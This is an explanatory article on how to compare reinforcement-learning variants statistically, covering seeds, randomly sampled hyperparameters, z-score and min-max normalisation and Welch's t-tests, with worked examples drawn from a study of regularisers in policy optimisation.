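# Comparing reinforcement-learning variants across randomly sampled hyperparameters with Welch's t-tests and average ranks

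## Why comparing reinforcement-learning methods needs statistics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers who propose a change to the training procedure usually support it by training agents with and without the change on some standard tasks and comparing the scores. But the scores also depend on chance, the settings the experimenter chose beforehand and the details of the code. Statistics helps separate the effect of the change from these other effects.

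### Runs, seeds and settings

A *run* is one complete training of an agent, and it produces one final score. That score is usually the *return*, the total reward the agent collects in an episode (one attempt at the task), averaged over the last episodes of the run. On HalfCheetah, a standard task with a simulated two-legged runner, returns range from below zero for an agent that fails to several thousand for one that runs well.

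The initial weights of the neural network, the agent's exploratory actions and sometimes the environment are random in a training run. The computer draws all of these from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the *seed*. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a training system for simulated robots, shows the effect of the seed in a hovering task. Five runs with the same seed ended with identical networks and a return of 18.43 each. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the mean.

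*Hyperparameters* are values that the experimenter fixes before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the network's weights) or the number of units in each layer. One combination of these values is a *hyperparameter setting*. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) liken an algorithm with one hyperparameter setting to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and the agent from a single run to one animal. One run of each algorithm is too few to compare them, just as one rat of each subspecies would be too few to compare how the subspecies perform in a maze.

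The variants being compared are called *methods*, and the *baseline* is the method without the proposed change. Often the change is a *regulariser*, an addition to training that constrains the network. For example, L2 regularisation discourages large weights by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Liu, Li, Kang and Darrell (2021) compared several regularisers with an unregularised baseline. Each method uses a *base algorithm*, the underlying learning rule, such as TRPO or PPO, two widely used rules that limit how far the agent's behaviour may shift in one update. A *cell* is one combination of base algorithm, task and hyperparameter setting, and the experimenter runs every method on several seeds within each cell.

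### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose an experimenter trains five agents with method A and five with method B in one cell. The *null hypothesis* is that the choice between A and B does not affect the returns. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis is true.

Suppose methods A and B are each run five times. If the methods do not differ, any five of the ten scores are equally likely to be labelled A, and there are 252 ways to choose those five. If every A run beats every B run, only that labelling and its reverse separate the groups completely, so p = 2/252, or about 0.008. With three runs per method there are only 20 labellings, so even complete separation gives p = 2/20 = 0.10. Welch's t-test computes its p-value from means and variances instead, and can give a lower value with three runs, but only by assuming something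 about the shape of the distribution.

By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p falls below 0.05. A *false positive* is a significant result where no difference exists, and a test that works as designed produces one in 5% of such cases. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size that does exist. Power rises with the number of seeds and the size of the difference, and falls as the scores get noisier. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 99 seeds per method when the seed-to-seed standard deviation is about five points.

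A finding with a p-value of 0.05 can have much more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations in which the true error rate at that level may be as high as 26%. If 100 comparisons are tested at the 5% level with 20% power, and the new method really is better in half of them, the 50 real improvements yield 10 significant results on average and the other 50 comparisons yield 2.5, so a fifth of the significant results are false. If the new method is better in only 10 of the 100, 4.5 of the 6.5 significant results are false, which is more than two thirds. Low power therefore makes significant results less trustworthy, as well as making real effects harder to detect.

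### The reproducibility debate

Debate over how to compare reinforcement-learning methods grew quickly after Henderson, Islam and colleagues released *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* in 2017, which appeared at the AAAI conference the following year. They trained agents with four base algorithms (TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR) on simulated movement tasks, chiefly HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Starting from default settings, they changed one hyperparameter at a time and ran each condition five times.

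"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" reports ten runs of TRPO on HalfCheetah with identical hyperparameters and different random seeds. The paper split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves diverged, and a two-sample t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Both groups used the same method, so this significant difference is a false positive.

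Both figures are averages over all of training, though, not a test of final scores. (A single test of five runs against five with t = −9.09 would give a p-value near 0.00002.) Successive points on a learning curve come from the same runs, so they add little independent evidence. Ten runs can also be split into two fives in 126 ways, and a sound test would find about one in twenty of those splits significant. So the experiment shows that two identical methods can look decisively different with five runs each, but not how often they will. An earlier paper from an overlapping team, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), also described this only as a possibility. It gave a further reason to worry, which was that several well-known codebases contained routines that search for the best seed.

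The evidence on hyperparameters and code is at least as striking. The table gives mean final returns on HalfCheetah, with standard errors over five runs, for three sizes of the policy network, which picks the actions. The numbers in the column heads are units per layer.

| Base algorithm and code | 64, 64 | 100, 50, 25 | 400, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2201 ± 323 | 1314 ± 340 | −1180 ± 444 |
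| TRPO, original code | 1939 ± 140 | 2151 ± 27 | 1791 ± 224 |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 ± 317 | 850 ± 378 | 738 ± 240 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 306 ± 261 | −155 ± 188 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 4198 ± 606 | 5600 ± 601 | 5579 ± 354 |

Network size can change how PPO compares with the original TRPO code. At the default size of 64 and 64 units, PPO is slightly ahead, by less than one standard error of the difference. At the largest size it is behind by almost 3000, about six standard errors. The large network that sharply lowers PPO's score does not harm DDPG and may help it. Results also depend on the code. Three implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters scored 1939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah at the default size. Their order depends on the environment, since the OpenAI version scored lowest of the three on HalfCheetah but highest on Hopper, with 2828.

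Henderson and colleagues also showed the opposite problem, where a large difference in mean return is not statistically significant. On a third task, Walker2d, ACKTR's mean return was 44% higher than DDPG's, but the t-test gave p = 0.334, and the 95% interval for the percentage difference ran from −81% to +112%. The runs are therefore consistent with ACKTR being much worse than DDPG or about twice as good.

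Practice has improved only a little since then. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed used five seeds or fewer. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) gives 5 to 20 as the current standard. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and warn that even thirty can be too few when the returns are badly skewed. Their example is DQN, another base algorithm, on a small navigation task where about 5% of runs fail badly. Ten runs will include no such failures about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the experimenter will then see a high mean and a reassuringly small spread.

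A recent case shows a researcher catching the problem in his own work. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, trains agents on comparisons alone: the learner finds out which of two attempts went better, and never sees a numerical reward. An early sweep with three seeds suggested that this method was the least sensitive to hyperparameters. Yu then pre-registered a larger test, which means that he wrote down the test, the decision rule and his predictions before starting the runs. It covered nine settings (three learning rates times three numbers of passes over each batch of data), with ten seeds per setting, on two tasks. The measure was the share of performance that survives at the worst setting,

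$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\min}-R_0}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\max}-R_0},$$

where AUC is the average return over training, the minimum and maximum run over the nine settings, and $R_0$ is a floor that the published figures put at about −177 for the first task and −500 for the second.

On the first task, LunarLander, the comparison method kept 0.89 and PPO 0.54. GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each attempt against others in its group, kept 0.86, which was not significantly different from 0.89. On Acrobot the order reversed, with PPO keeping 0.92, GRPO 0.83 and the comparison method 0.74. Yu had predicted that his method would be more robust than PPO on both tasks, and he withdrew the claim. More seeds would not have been enough without a second task, since on LunarLander alone the comparison method would still have been well ahead of PPO. In a separate ten-seed experiment on Acrobot, one run of the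 comparison method ended below −400 while the average was −128. If one run in ten fails like that, three seeds at a given setting will include no such failure 73% of the time.

### Why one default setting is not enough

Running more seeds at a single hyperparameter setting gives a better estimate of the mean return at that setting, but no information about other settings. Many studies nonetheless run every method at the defaults of a code library. Patterson and colleagues point out that the library's developers probably chose those defaults on a small set of simulated environments.

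Changing the method can change which hyperparameter settings work best. When Henderson and colleagues gave PPO the large network, each update changed the agent's behaviour about 34 times as much as with the small one, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. The large network might have performed well with a lower learning rate or a tighter limit on updates. A regulariser can interact with the learning rate in a similar way, helping when updates are large and slowing learning when they are already small. An experimenter who tries only one learning rate will see only one of these effects and may assume it holds at every learning rate.

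*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) measured how much hyperparameter settings matter compared with seeds in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and does not act during training. It compared ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Returns varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% after outlying settings were removed. This is partly because the search covered a wide range of settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Still, library defaults averaged 0.47 and tuned settings 0.93, on a scale where 1 is the performance of whoever or whatever generated the data.

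Default settings can also determine which algorithm scores higher. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes how the developers of an algorithm named SimPLe reported beating an older one, Rainbow, on Atari games with little training data, but Rainbow was significantly stronger once other researchers tuned it properly. The effect of a setting also depends on the task. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) reports the greatest sensitivity on HalfCheetah and little on the simple task of balancing a pendulum.

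One solution is to draw several hyperparameter settings at random from a stated range and run every method with each of them. The result then no longer depends on one person's choice of learning rate.

### Tested settings and new ones

Researchers can use a study of this kind to test whether method A beats method B on the hyperparameter settings and tasks they tried, or whether A would beat B on new settings and tasks from the same range. The average difference between A and B may be the same for both questions, but its uncertainty differs.

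Suppose the experimenter draws $m$ settings at random for one task and runs each method on $n$ separate seeds at each setting. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between seeds, and $\sigma_D$ the standard deviation, from setting to setting, of the true difference between A and B. For the tested settings, only the seeds are a source of error, and the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{mn}.$$

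For new settings, the luck of which settings came up counts too:

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{m}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{mn}.$$

With five settings, five seeds per setting, $\sigma = 300$ and $\sigma_D = 200$, the standard error is about 85 for the tested settings and 123 for new ones. Using 100 seeds per setting reduces the error to 19 for the tested settings, but only to 91 for new ones. Beyond a certain point, reducing the error for new settings requires sampling more settings.

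The same reasoning applies to tasks. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates the sources of error for an agent in a world with computer-generated maps. More training seeds reduce one source, more maps reduce another, and more test episodes reduce a third. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of 10 to 15 from their 57 continuous-control datasets, about the size of a typical published benchmark. In 21 to 25% of cases, a different algorithm won than on the full collection.

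Generalising across tasks is also difficult, because researchers rarely draw them at random. Benchmarks include HalfCheetah and Hopper because the field is used to them, and nobody has defined the population of tasks they are supposed to represent. An experimenter can sample learning rates from a stated range and use statistics to generalise to that range, but a claim about new tasks needs an argument that they resemble the tested ones. Patterson and colleagues doubt that anyone could gather enough evidence to show that one algorithm is better in general.

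## How sampled settings become z-scores

Regularisation is routine in most of deep learning, but reinforcement-learning researchers long paid it little attention, possibly because they usually train and test an agent in the same environment. In *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues asked whether it helps agents learn to move simulated bodies. They first compared methods at default hyperparameter settings, then repeated the comparison at randomly sampled settings because the defaults were not necessarily good. On the Humanoid task, for example, PPO without regularisation did not converge at its defaults.

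### Methods, algorithms and tasks

The study has seven methods, an unregularised baseline and six regularisers:

- L2 regularisation adds the penalty on squared weights, here $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times their sum, where $\lambda$ sets the strength.
- L1 regularisation adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.
- Weight clipping moves any weight that leaves a fixed interval, such as −0.2 to 0.2, back to the edge of that interval.
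- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during each update.
- Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network by their mean and standard deviation in the current batch of data.
- Entropy regularisation rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions random, so that it goes on exploring.

In the main comparison, each regulariser acts alone and only on the policy network, but regularisers can interact. When Liu and colleagues combined L2 with entropy regularisation in three cases, the combination did better than either one alone in one case, about the same in another and worse in the third. Kleuker (2025) found in *On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent* that two regularisers can partly substitute for each other, but that robust performance depends on their precise combination.

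Three of the four base algorithms (A2C, TRPO and PPO) are on-policy, so each update uses only data the agent has just collected. The fourth, SAC, is off-policy. It stores up to a million past steps and learns from random samples of them. TRPO has six methods instead of seven because, with dropout, almost every update exceeded TRPO's limit on changes in behaviour and the network could not learn.

The default-setting experiments covered nine tasks. To limit computation, the team tested the sampled settings on only five. They class Hopper and Walker as easy, and Ant, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup as hard. Four base algorithms with five settings each make 100 cells across the five tasks. With five seeds per method in every cell, there were 3375 runs, not counting those used to tune the regularisers' strengths.

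That is a lot of computing for seven methods, but much less than another study from the same conference used. In *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?*, Andrychowicz (2021) reports training more than 250,000 agents on five continuous-control tasks to examine over 50 design choices. Liu's team varied only two or three hyperparameters per base algorithm.

### How the team drew the settings

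For each base algorithm, Liu and colleagues listed a few values of the learning rate and of other hyperparameters the algorithm is sensitive to, then sampled five combinations. They used the same five for every task and every method, so the 100 cells contain 20 distinct settings.

| Base algorithm | Hyperparameters and their possible values | Combinations | Draws that differ from the default in one value |
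|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | learning rate (0.0002, 0.0007, 0.002); steps between updates (3, 5, 16, 32); parallel copies of the environment (1, 4) | 24 | 1 |
| TRPO | learning rate of the value network (0.0003, 0.0005, 0.001); steps between updates (1024, 2048, 4096, 8192) | 12 | 2 |
| PPO | learning rate (two options); parallel copies (1, 2, 4, 8); clipping range (0.1, 0.2) | 16 | 2 |
| SAC | learning rate (0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001); target smoothing (0.001, 0.005, 0.01); reward scale (small, default, large) | 27 | 2 |

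The value network predicts future reward and helps train the policy network. PPO's clipping range sets how far an update can change the probability of an action before further change stops improving the training objective. SAC's target smoothing sets how quickly a slow-moving copy of its value network follows the original.

Seven of the 20 settings therefore differ from the default in only one value. One PPO setting, for example, keeps the default learning rate and single environment but narrows the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.1. Seven is close to the average of about six that random draws would produce, because the grids are small and contain the default values. The sampled settings are thus partly a second test of the region near the defaults.

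Other draws are far from the default. A2C normally updates its network after five steps in one environment. In one sampled setting, it collects 32 steps in each of four environments, or 128 steps per update, and its learning rate is nearly three times as high. Over five million steps, the length of a Hopper run at the defaults, it makes about 39,000 updates instead of a million.

PPO's learning-rate options differ between the text and the list of sampled settings. In the text, they are 0.0001 with linear decay and a constant 0.0003, but in the list they are 0.0003 with linear decay and a constant 0.0001. The error is probably in the text, because the default is also 0.0003 with linear decay. A grid built from the text alone would contain none of the five PPO settings in the list.

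SAC's reward scale, a number that multiplies every reward before the agent learns from it, is ambiguous in a different way. "Small" means 3 instead of 5 on Hopper, Walker and Ant, 4 instead of 20 on Humanoid, and 20 instead of 100 on HumanoidStandup. The "small" setting therefore reduces the scale by 40% on the first three tasks and by 80% on the other two.

These grids limit what the results can support. For TRPO, five draws cover a large part of the 12 combinations, so the experiment is informative about the grid as a whole. If the 12 combinations are all that matters, the part of the variance that comes from the luck of the draw is only 7/11 of what it would be with an unlimited supply of settings. But the grid leaves out the limit on behaviour change, which is the hyperparameter that controls the size of TRPO's policy updates. A regulariser might matter more or less when that limit is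 looser, and none of the 25 TRPO cells can show it. The grids also leave out network size, which changed PPO's results so much in the experiments by Henderson and colleagues. (Liu's team did vary network width and depth separately, in a few examples.)

### From returns to z-scores

Returns from different tasks are on different scales. On HumanoidStandup they can exceed 100,000, while on Hopper they stay in the low thousands. A plain average over tasks would therefore depend almost entirely on the HumanoidStandup result. A z-score removes the scale by subtracting the mean of a pool of returns from each return and dividing by the pool's standard deviation.

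Suppose a pool contains $k$ methods with $n$ runs each, and $R_{js}$ is the return of method $j$ with seed $s$. Then

$$z_{js}=\frac{R_{js}-\bar R}{S},\qquad \bar R=\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{j,s}R_{js},\qquad S=\sqrt{\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{j,s}\left(R_{js}-\bar R\right)^2}.$$

The pool includes the baseline and all the regularisers. At the default settings, the pool for each base algorithm and task has 35 runs, from seven methods with five seeds each, or 30 runs for TRPO. A method's score is the average of its z-scores over seeds, then over tasks and, for the sampled experiments, over settings. The totals also average over the four base algorithms.

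The table shows these totals for five of the methods. The default-setting column comes from a larger version of that experiment, with ten seeds on six tasks (the five from the sampled experiment plus HalfCheetah).

| Method | Sampled settings | Default settings |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| L1 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Baseline | 0.03 | −0.20 |
| Batch normalisation | −0.98 | −1.06 |

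L2 comes first and batch normalisation last in both columns. Entropy regularisation, which reinforcement-learning researchers use much more often than L2, is slightly ahead of L1 at the defaults but well behind it at the sampled settings.

Regularisation's advantage over the baseline also shrinks at the sampled settings. L2's lead falls from 0.75 at the defaults to 0.43, and entropy's falls from 0.51 to 0.14. The mix of tasks does not explain this, because regularisation helps most on hard tasks, which make up three of the five tasks in the sampled experiment but only three of the six at the defaults. With the same mix, L2's lead at the defaults would be even larger, at about 0.86. A wider spread within the pools would also shrink the leads, but it should have shrunk the baseline's lead over batch normalisation too, and that lead grew from 0.86 to 1.01. Most likely, the baseline had some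 poor defaults, as with PPO on Humanoid, and comparing methods only at the defaults made regularisation look more helpful than it is over the wider range of settings.

Liu and colleagues also counted the cells in which a regulariser improved on the baseline by their own criterion. L2 did so in 40 of the 100 cells, L1 in 37, weight clipping in 35, entropy in 26, batch normalisation in 12, and dropout in 11 of its 75. The average z-score of 0.46 does not show that even the best regulariser produced a clear improvement in fewer than half of the cells.

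### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an experimenter runs three methods on one task with two seeds each, at a low and a high learning rate, and computes z-scores separately within each cell.

| Method | Returns, low rate | Average z, low rate | Returns, high rate | Average z, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2100, 2300 | 0.77 | 1900, 2100 | 0.60 |
| L2 | 1900, 2100 | −0.77 | 2100, 2300 | 0.81 |
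| Batch normalisation | 2000, 2200 | 0.00 | 0, 200 | −1.40 |

The baseline averages 200 points more than L2 at the low rate and 200 fewer at the high rate. Batch normalisation works at the low rate, but its scores collapse at the high one. The pool's standard deviation is 129 at the low rate and 952 at the high.

#### A failing method lifts the others

The z-scores in a pool sum to zero because they measure distances from the pool's mean. A low z-score for one method therefore raises the z-scores of others. At the high learning rate, the baseline does worse than L2 but still has a z-score of 0.60. If batch normalisation had scored 2000 and 2200 there as well, the baseline's z-score would have been −0.77 with the same returns.

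The effect is still considerable with seven methods. If one method scores far below the other six, which are about equal, its z-score is near −2.45 and theirs are about 0.41 each. If two methods fail this way, the other five have z-scores of about 0.63 each.

Something similar happened with A2C. In the ten-seed experiment at the default settings, dropout averaged −1.16 on the easy tasks and batch normalisation −1.19, while the other five methods averaged 0.47. The baseline's 0.34 was positive but below the average of those five. At the sampled settings, the baseline's total of 0.03 was near the middle of the scale, but below the average of about 0.17 for the methods other than batch normalisation.

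A z-score is therefore informative only when compared with another score from the same pools, and cannot show on its own whether a method beat the baseline. In a side experiment with a fifth base algorithm, DDPG, batch normalisation had a negative average z-score of −0.17, but this was well above the baseline's −0.71. On five Atari games, weight clipping had a positive score of 0.03, which was below the baseline's 0.07.

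#### Within one cell, the t-statistic stays the same

The t-statistic is the difference between two means divided by the standard error of that difference. At the high learning rate, L2 leads the baseline by 200 points, the standard error is 141, and t is 1.41. Standardising subtracts the same number from every return, which leaves the difference unchanged, and then divides every return by 952. The difference becomes 0.21 and the standard error 0.149, so t is still 1.41. In symbols, with $\mathrm{SE}$ for the standard error,

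$$\frac{(\bar R_A-\bar R_B)/S}{\mathrm{SE}/S}=\frac{\bar R_A-\bar R_B}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

When batch normalisation collapses, L2's lead in z-scores shrinks from 1.55 to 0.21, but the t-statistic does not change. Using z-scores therefore makes no difference to an experimenter who tests one cell at a time.

#### Across cells, the pools set the weights

The neutrality ends when the experimenter combines cells. Over $C$ cells, the average difference in z-scores between methods A and B is

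$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\bar R_{A,c}-\bar R_{B,c}}{S_c},$$

so a difference in returns counts for more where the pool's standard deviation $S_c$ is small. In the example, the two differences of 200 points cancel, and L2 and the baseline have the same mean return of 2100. In z-scores, L2 is behind by 1.55 at the low rate and ahead by only 0.21 at the high rate. On average it trails by 0.67. A t-test on the four raw returns of each method gives t = 0, while the same test on the z-scores gives −1.04.

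Batch normalisation alone determines which of L2 and the baseline comes out ahead here, even though it has nothing to do with the comparison between them. If the experimenter removes it and standardises again, both pools have a standard deviation of 141, L2 is behind by 1.41 in one cell and ahead by 1.41 in the other, and the average difference is zero.

The reason is that the pool's variance has two parts. With equal numbers of runs,

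$$S_c^2=\text{average variance within methods}+\text{variance of the method means}.$$

It makes sense for the variance within methods to affect the weights, because a difference of 200 points means less where the seeds alone produce large swings. On HalfCheetah, for example, Liu and colleagues observed that some runs of A2C, TRPO and PPO end with the simulated cheetah running upside down on its head and never exceed 2200. In the other runs, the cheetah runs on its legs and almost always exceeds 4000. It makes less sense for the variance of the method means to affect the weights, because that variance depends on which methods the experimenter happened to include. At the high learning rate in the example, it accounts for 99% of the pool's variance.

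Strong and weak methods thus both affect how much a cell counts. A cell where a poor regulariser collapses counts less towards whether L2 beats the baseline than a cell where every method works. In the real study, dropout's absence changed the pools for TRPO, and two failing methods widened the pools for A2C.

A simple fix is to divide by the average standard deviation within methods instead of the standard deviation of the whole pool. In the example, this gives L2 a difference of −1.41 at the low rate and 1.41 at the high rate, whether or not batch normalisation is included. With seven methods and five seeds, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 13% if the returns are roughly normal and equally variable. Dividing by the baseline's standard deviation alone would make the scale fully independent of the other methods, but with only five runs the relative error would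 be about 35%.

### One pool per task or one per setting

Liu and colleagues describe their calculations by base algorithm and task, using PPO on Ant as the example. They do not say whether they standardised each of the five settings separately, with 35 runs per pool, or combined all five into one pool of 175 runs.

Whether the settings share a pool can change the result. With one pool for both learning rates in the worked example, every return has the same divisor, so the two differences of 200 points cancel and L2 ties with the baseline. With separate pools, L2 trails by 0.67. A joint pool keeps the order of the methods' mean returns on each task, which separate pools may not do, but it also leaves the differences between settings in the scores. If every method does badly at one learning rate, all the scores there are low, and this variation makes a real difference between methods harder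 to detect unless the test compares runs at the same setting.

The published averages don't show whether the z-scores were computed separately for each combination of task and setting or once per task, because z-scores sum to zero and have a variance of one either way. On the hard tasks, the study's average ranks are multiples of one fifteenth, which fits a separate ranking for each of the 15 combinations of three tasks and five settings. A single ranking per task would have given multiples of one third. This hints that the z-scores were also computed separately for each combination, but the ranks come from a different calculation, and only the released code can confirm it.

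### Negative returns

Liu and colleagues set negative returns to zero before standardising, which limits how much a disastrous run can distort the pool. Suppose batch normalisation had scored −3000 and −2800 at the high learning rate in the worked example. Clipping those returns to zero would reduce the pool's standard deviation from about 2360 to 997 and increase L2's lead over the baseline from 0.08 to 0.20.

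Clipping negative returns to zero discards information about bad runs. A method that ends at −100 and one that ends at −3000 become equal, and a method whose runs all end below zero appears to have no variation between seeds. Because clipping changes only the negative returns, it can also change the t-statistic of any comparison within a cell that involves one.

Whether zero is a natural floor for clipping depends on the task's reward. If a designer subtracted a constant from the reward at every step, many ordinary runs could score below zero, and clipping would erase the differences between them.

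### Scaled returns

The study's second way of putting tasks on a common scale is min-max scaling. In general it maps a set of values onto the range from 0 to 1:

$$x'=\frac{x-\min(x)}{\max(x)-\min(x)}.$$

Liu and colleagues scale returns using zero as the minimum and the best method's mean return as the maximum. A scaled return is therefore a method's return as a percentage of the best method's mean, with negative returns clipped to zero. The totals below cover nine tasks at the default settings and five at the sampled ones. The averages for dropout exclude TRPO.

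| Method | Sampled settings | Default settings |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91.7 | 86.2 |
| L2 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Weight clipping | 89.0 | 83.4 |
| Entropy | 84.6 | 85.3 |
| Baseline | 81.5 | 71.5 |
| Dropout | 63.7 | 52.2 |
| Batch normalisation | 52.1 | 35.1 |

At the sampled settings, L1 is 0.2 points ahead of L2, whereas it was 0.02 behind in z-scores. Neither difference is large enough to matter. The baseline gains ten points from the default to the sampled settings, while L2 gains just over one. The tasks are not the same, but this agrees with the earlier interpretation that the default settings disadvantaged the baseline.

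Scaled returns are easier to interpret than z-scores, and a failing method cannot raise the other methods' scores. In the worked example at the high learning rate, L2 scores 100 and the baseline 91, however badly batch normalisation performs. However, adding a new best method lowers every other score in the cell.

Scaled returns also depend on the zero point of the reward. If every return in the example were 10,000 points higher, the baseline would score 98 instead of 91 even though the agents behaved the same, while the z-scores would not change. In HumanoidStandup, the reward depends largely on the height of the body, so an agent that never gets up still collects tens of thousands of points, and a large difference in behaviour can look small as a percentage of the best return.

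Scaled returns and z-scores can weight the same evidence very differently. On the easy tasks at the default settings, entropy regularisation beat the baseline by 36 points of scaled return with A2C (100.0 against 64.1) and by about 4 points with SAC (94.9 against 90.5). In the ten-seed z-scores, the same advantages are 0.81 and 0.50, so a point of scaled return counts about five times as much with SAC as with A2C. With A2C, dropout and batch normalisation scored close to zero, which widened the spread of the pooled scores. All seven methods did well with SAC, so even small differences in return produced sizeable differences in z-score.

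The better weighting depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a regulariser for its practical benefit will care more about 36% of the best return than about 4%, while someone asking whether it has any consistent effect may want the small but regular difference with SAC to count. Experimenters can avoid relying on either weighting by publishing the mean and standard deviation of the raw returns in every cell, so that readers can compute both scales or use their own.

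## Welch's t-test step by step

Once every run has a score, Liu and colleagues use Welch's t-test to check whether the gap between two methods is larger than chance would produce. The test does not assume that the two methods' scores have equal variances.

### The formula

Suppose method A has $N_A$ runs with mean $\bar x_A$ and standard deviation $s_A$, and method B has $N_B$ runs with mean $\bar x_B$ and standard deviation $s_B$. The test statistic is

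$$t=\frac{\bar x_A-\bar x_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_A^2}{N_A}+\dfrac{s_B^2}{N_B}}}.$$

The denominator, the standard error, estimates how much the difference would vary if someone repeated all the runs with new seeds. A large $t$, positive or negative, is unlikely if the true means are equal. To find out how unlikely, the experimenter compares $t$ with the t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fatter tails than the normal curve. The tails are fatter because $s_A$ and $s_B$ are only estimates, and a few runs can easily make them too small. A number called the *degrees of freedom*, $\nu$, sets how fat they are. Welch's test approximates it with the Welch–Satterthwaite equation:

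$$\nu\approx\frac{\left(\dfrac{s_A^2}{N_A}+\dfrac{s_B^2}{N_B}\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/N_A)^2}{N_A-1}+\dfrac{(s_B^2/N_B)^2}{N_B-1}}.$$

With five runs per method, $\nu$ is 8 if the two standard deviations are equal and falls towards 4 if one of them is much larger. For a p-value below 0.05, the difference must exceed 2.31 standard errors at 8 degrees of freedom and 2.78 at 4. With very many runs, 1.96 is enough.

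### Five runs per method

*How Many Random Seeds?* compares two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that adds noise to the weights of its network. Over five runs each, the action-noise version had a mean return of 3523 (standard deviation 1341) and the weight-noise version had a mean return of 4905 (standard deviation 990).

The difference is 1382. The squared standard deviations divided by five are 359,656 and 196,020, which add up to 555,676. The square root of that sum is the standard error, 745, so

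$$t=\frac{1382}{745}=1.85,\qquad \nu\approx\frac{555{,}676^2}{359{,}656^2/4+196{,}020^2/4}=7.36.$$

The t statistic is below the threshold of 2.34 for 7.36 degrees of freedom, so the difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.10). The 95% confidence interval is 1382 ± 2.34 × 745, or −364 to 3128. Weight noise could therefore score anywhere from slightly lower than action noise to almost 90% higher.

With ten runs per method, the means are 3690 and 5323 and the standard deviations are 1086 and 1454. The standard error falls to 574, $t$ rises to 2.85, and $\nu$ more than doubles to 16.7, giving a p-value of about 0.011. The tutorial reports 0.0037, which is inconsistent with its own means and standard deviations, but the difference is significant either way.

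An experimenter should not keep adding runs until a difference becomes significant. Testing at five runs and again at ten, and accepting a significant result from either test, raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 8%.

Five runs are enough to detect some large differences. When Liu and colleagues trained PPO on Humanoid at its default settings, the return was 3485 ± 302 for the baseline and 8148 ± 335 with L2 regularisation. This gives a $t$ of about 23 if the ± figures are standard deviations, or about 10 if they are standard errors.

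### Why unequal variances matter

The older Student's t-test assumes that both methods have the same variance and estimates it from all the runs together. This assumption is often false in reinforcement learning, because a method that works on every seed has much lower variance than one that fails on some.

With equal numbers of runs, Student's and Welch's tests give the same $t$ and differ only in their degrees of freedom. In the DDPG example, Student's test has 8 degrees of freedom and Welch's has 7.36, which hardly changes the p-value. The choice of test matters much only when the numbers of runs are unequal. Suppose an experimenter runs an unstable new method 5 times, with a standard deviation of 1000, and a stable baseline 20 times, with a standard deviation of 250. The means differ by 500.

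| Test | Standard error | t | Degrees of freedom | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 237 | 2.11 | 23 | 0.046 |
| Welch | 451 | 1.11 | 4.1 | 0.33 |

Student's t-test pools the variances, so its estimate comes mostly from the 20 steady baseline runs and is far too small for the five erratic runs of the new method. Welch's test estimates the two variances separately. It performs almost as well as Student's test when the variances are equal, so there is little reason to use Student's test.

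### Reconstructing a published p-value

Liu and colleagues compared entropy regularisation with the baseline across all the sampled settings. The average z-score is 0.17 for entropy regularisation and 0.03 for the baseline, each from 500 scores (five seeds in each of the 100 cells), and the published p-value is 0.01. The tables omit the standard deviations of these scores, but readers can work out a typical one.

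The z-scores have a total variance of 1, part of it within methods and part between the method means. Weight clipping averages 0.28 and dropout −0.55. With the five averages given earlier, and weighted by the number of scores, the seven means have a variance of 0.25. This leaves 0.75 for the average variance within a method, which is a standard deviation of 0.86. If entropy and the baseline are both typical in this respect,

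$$t=\frac{0.17-0.03}{0.86\sqrt{2/500}}\approx 2.6,$$

and the p-value is about 0.01, as published. Rounding of the two means leaves some room: the true difference could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.15, and the p-value from 0.018 to 0.006.

The same calculation works for each base algorithm, with 125 scores per method.

| Base algorithm | Baseline | Entropy | SD within methods | t | p, reconstructed | p, published |
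|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
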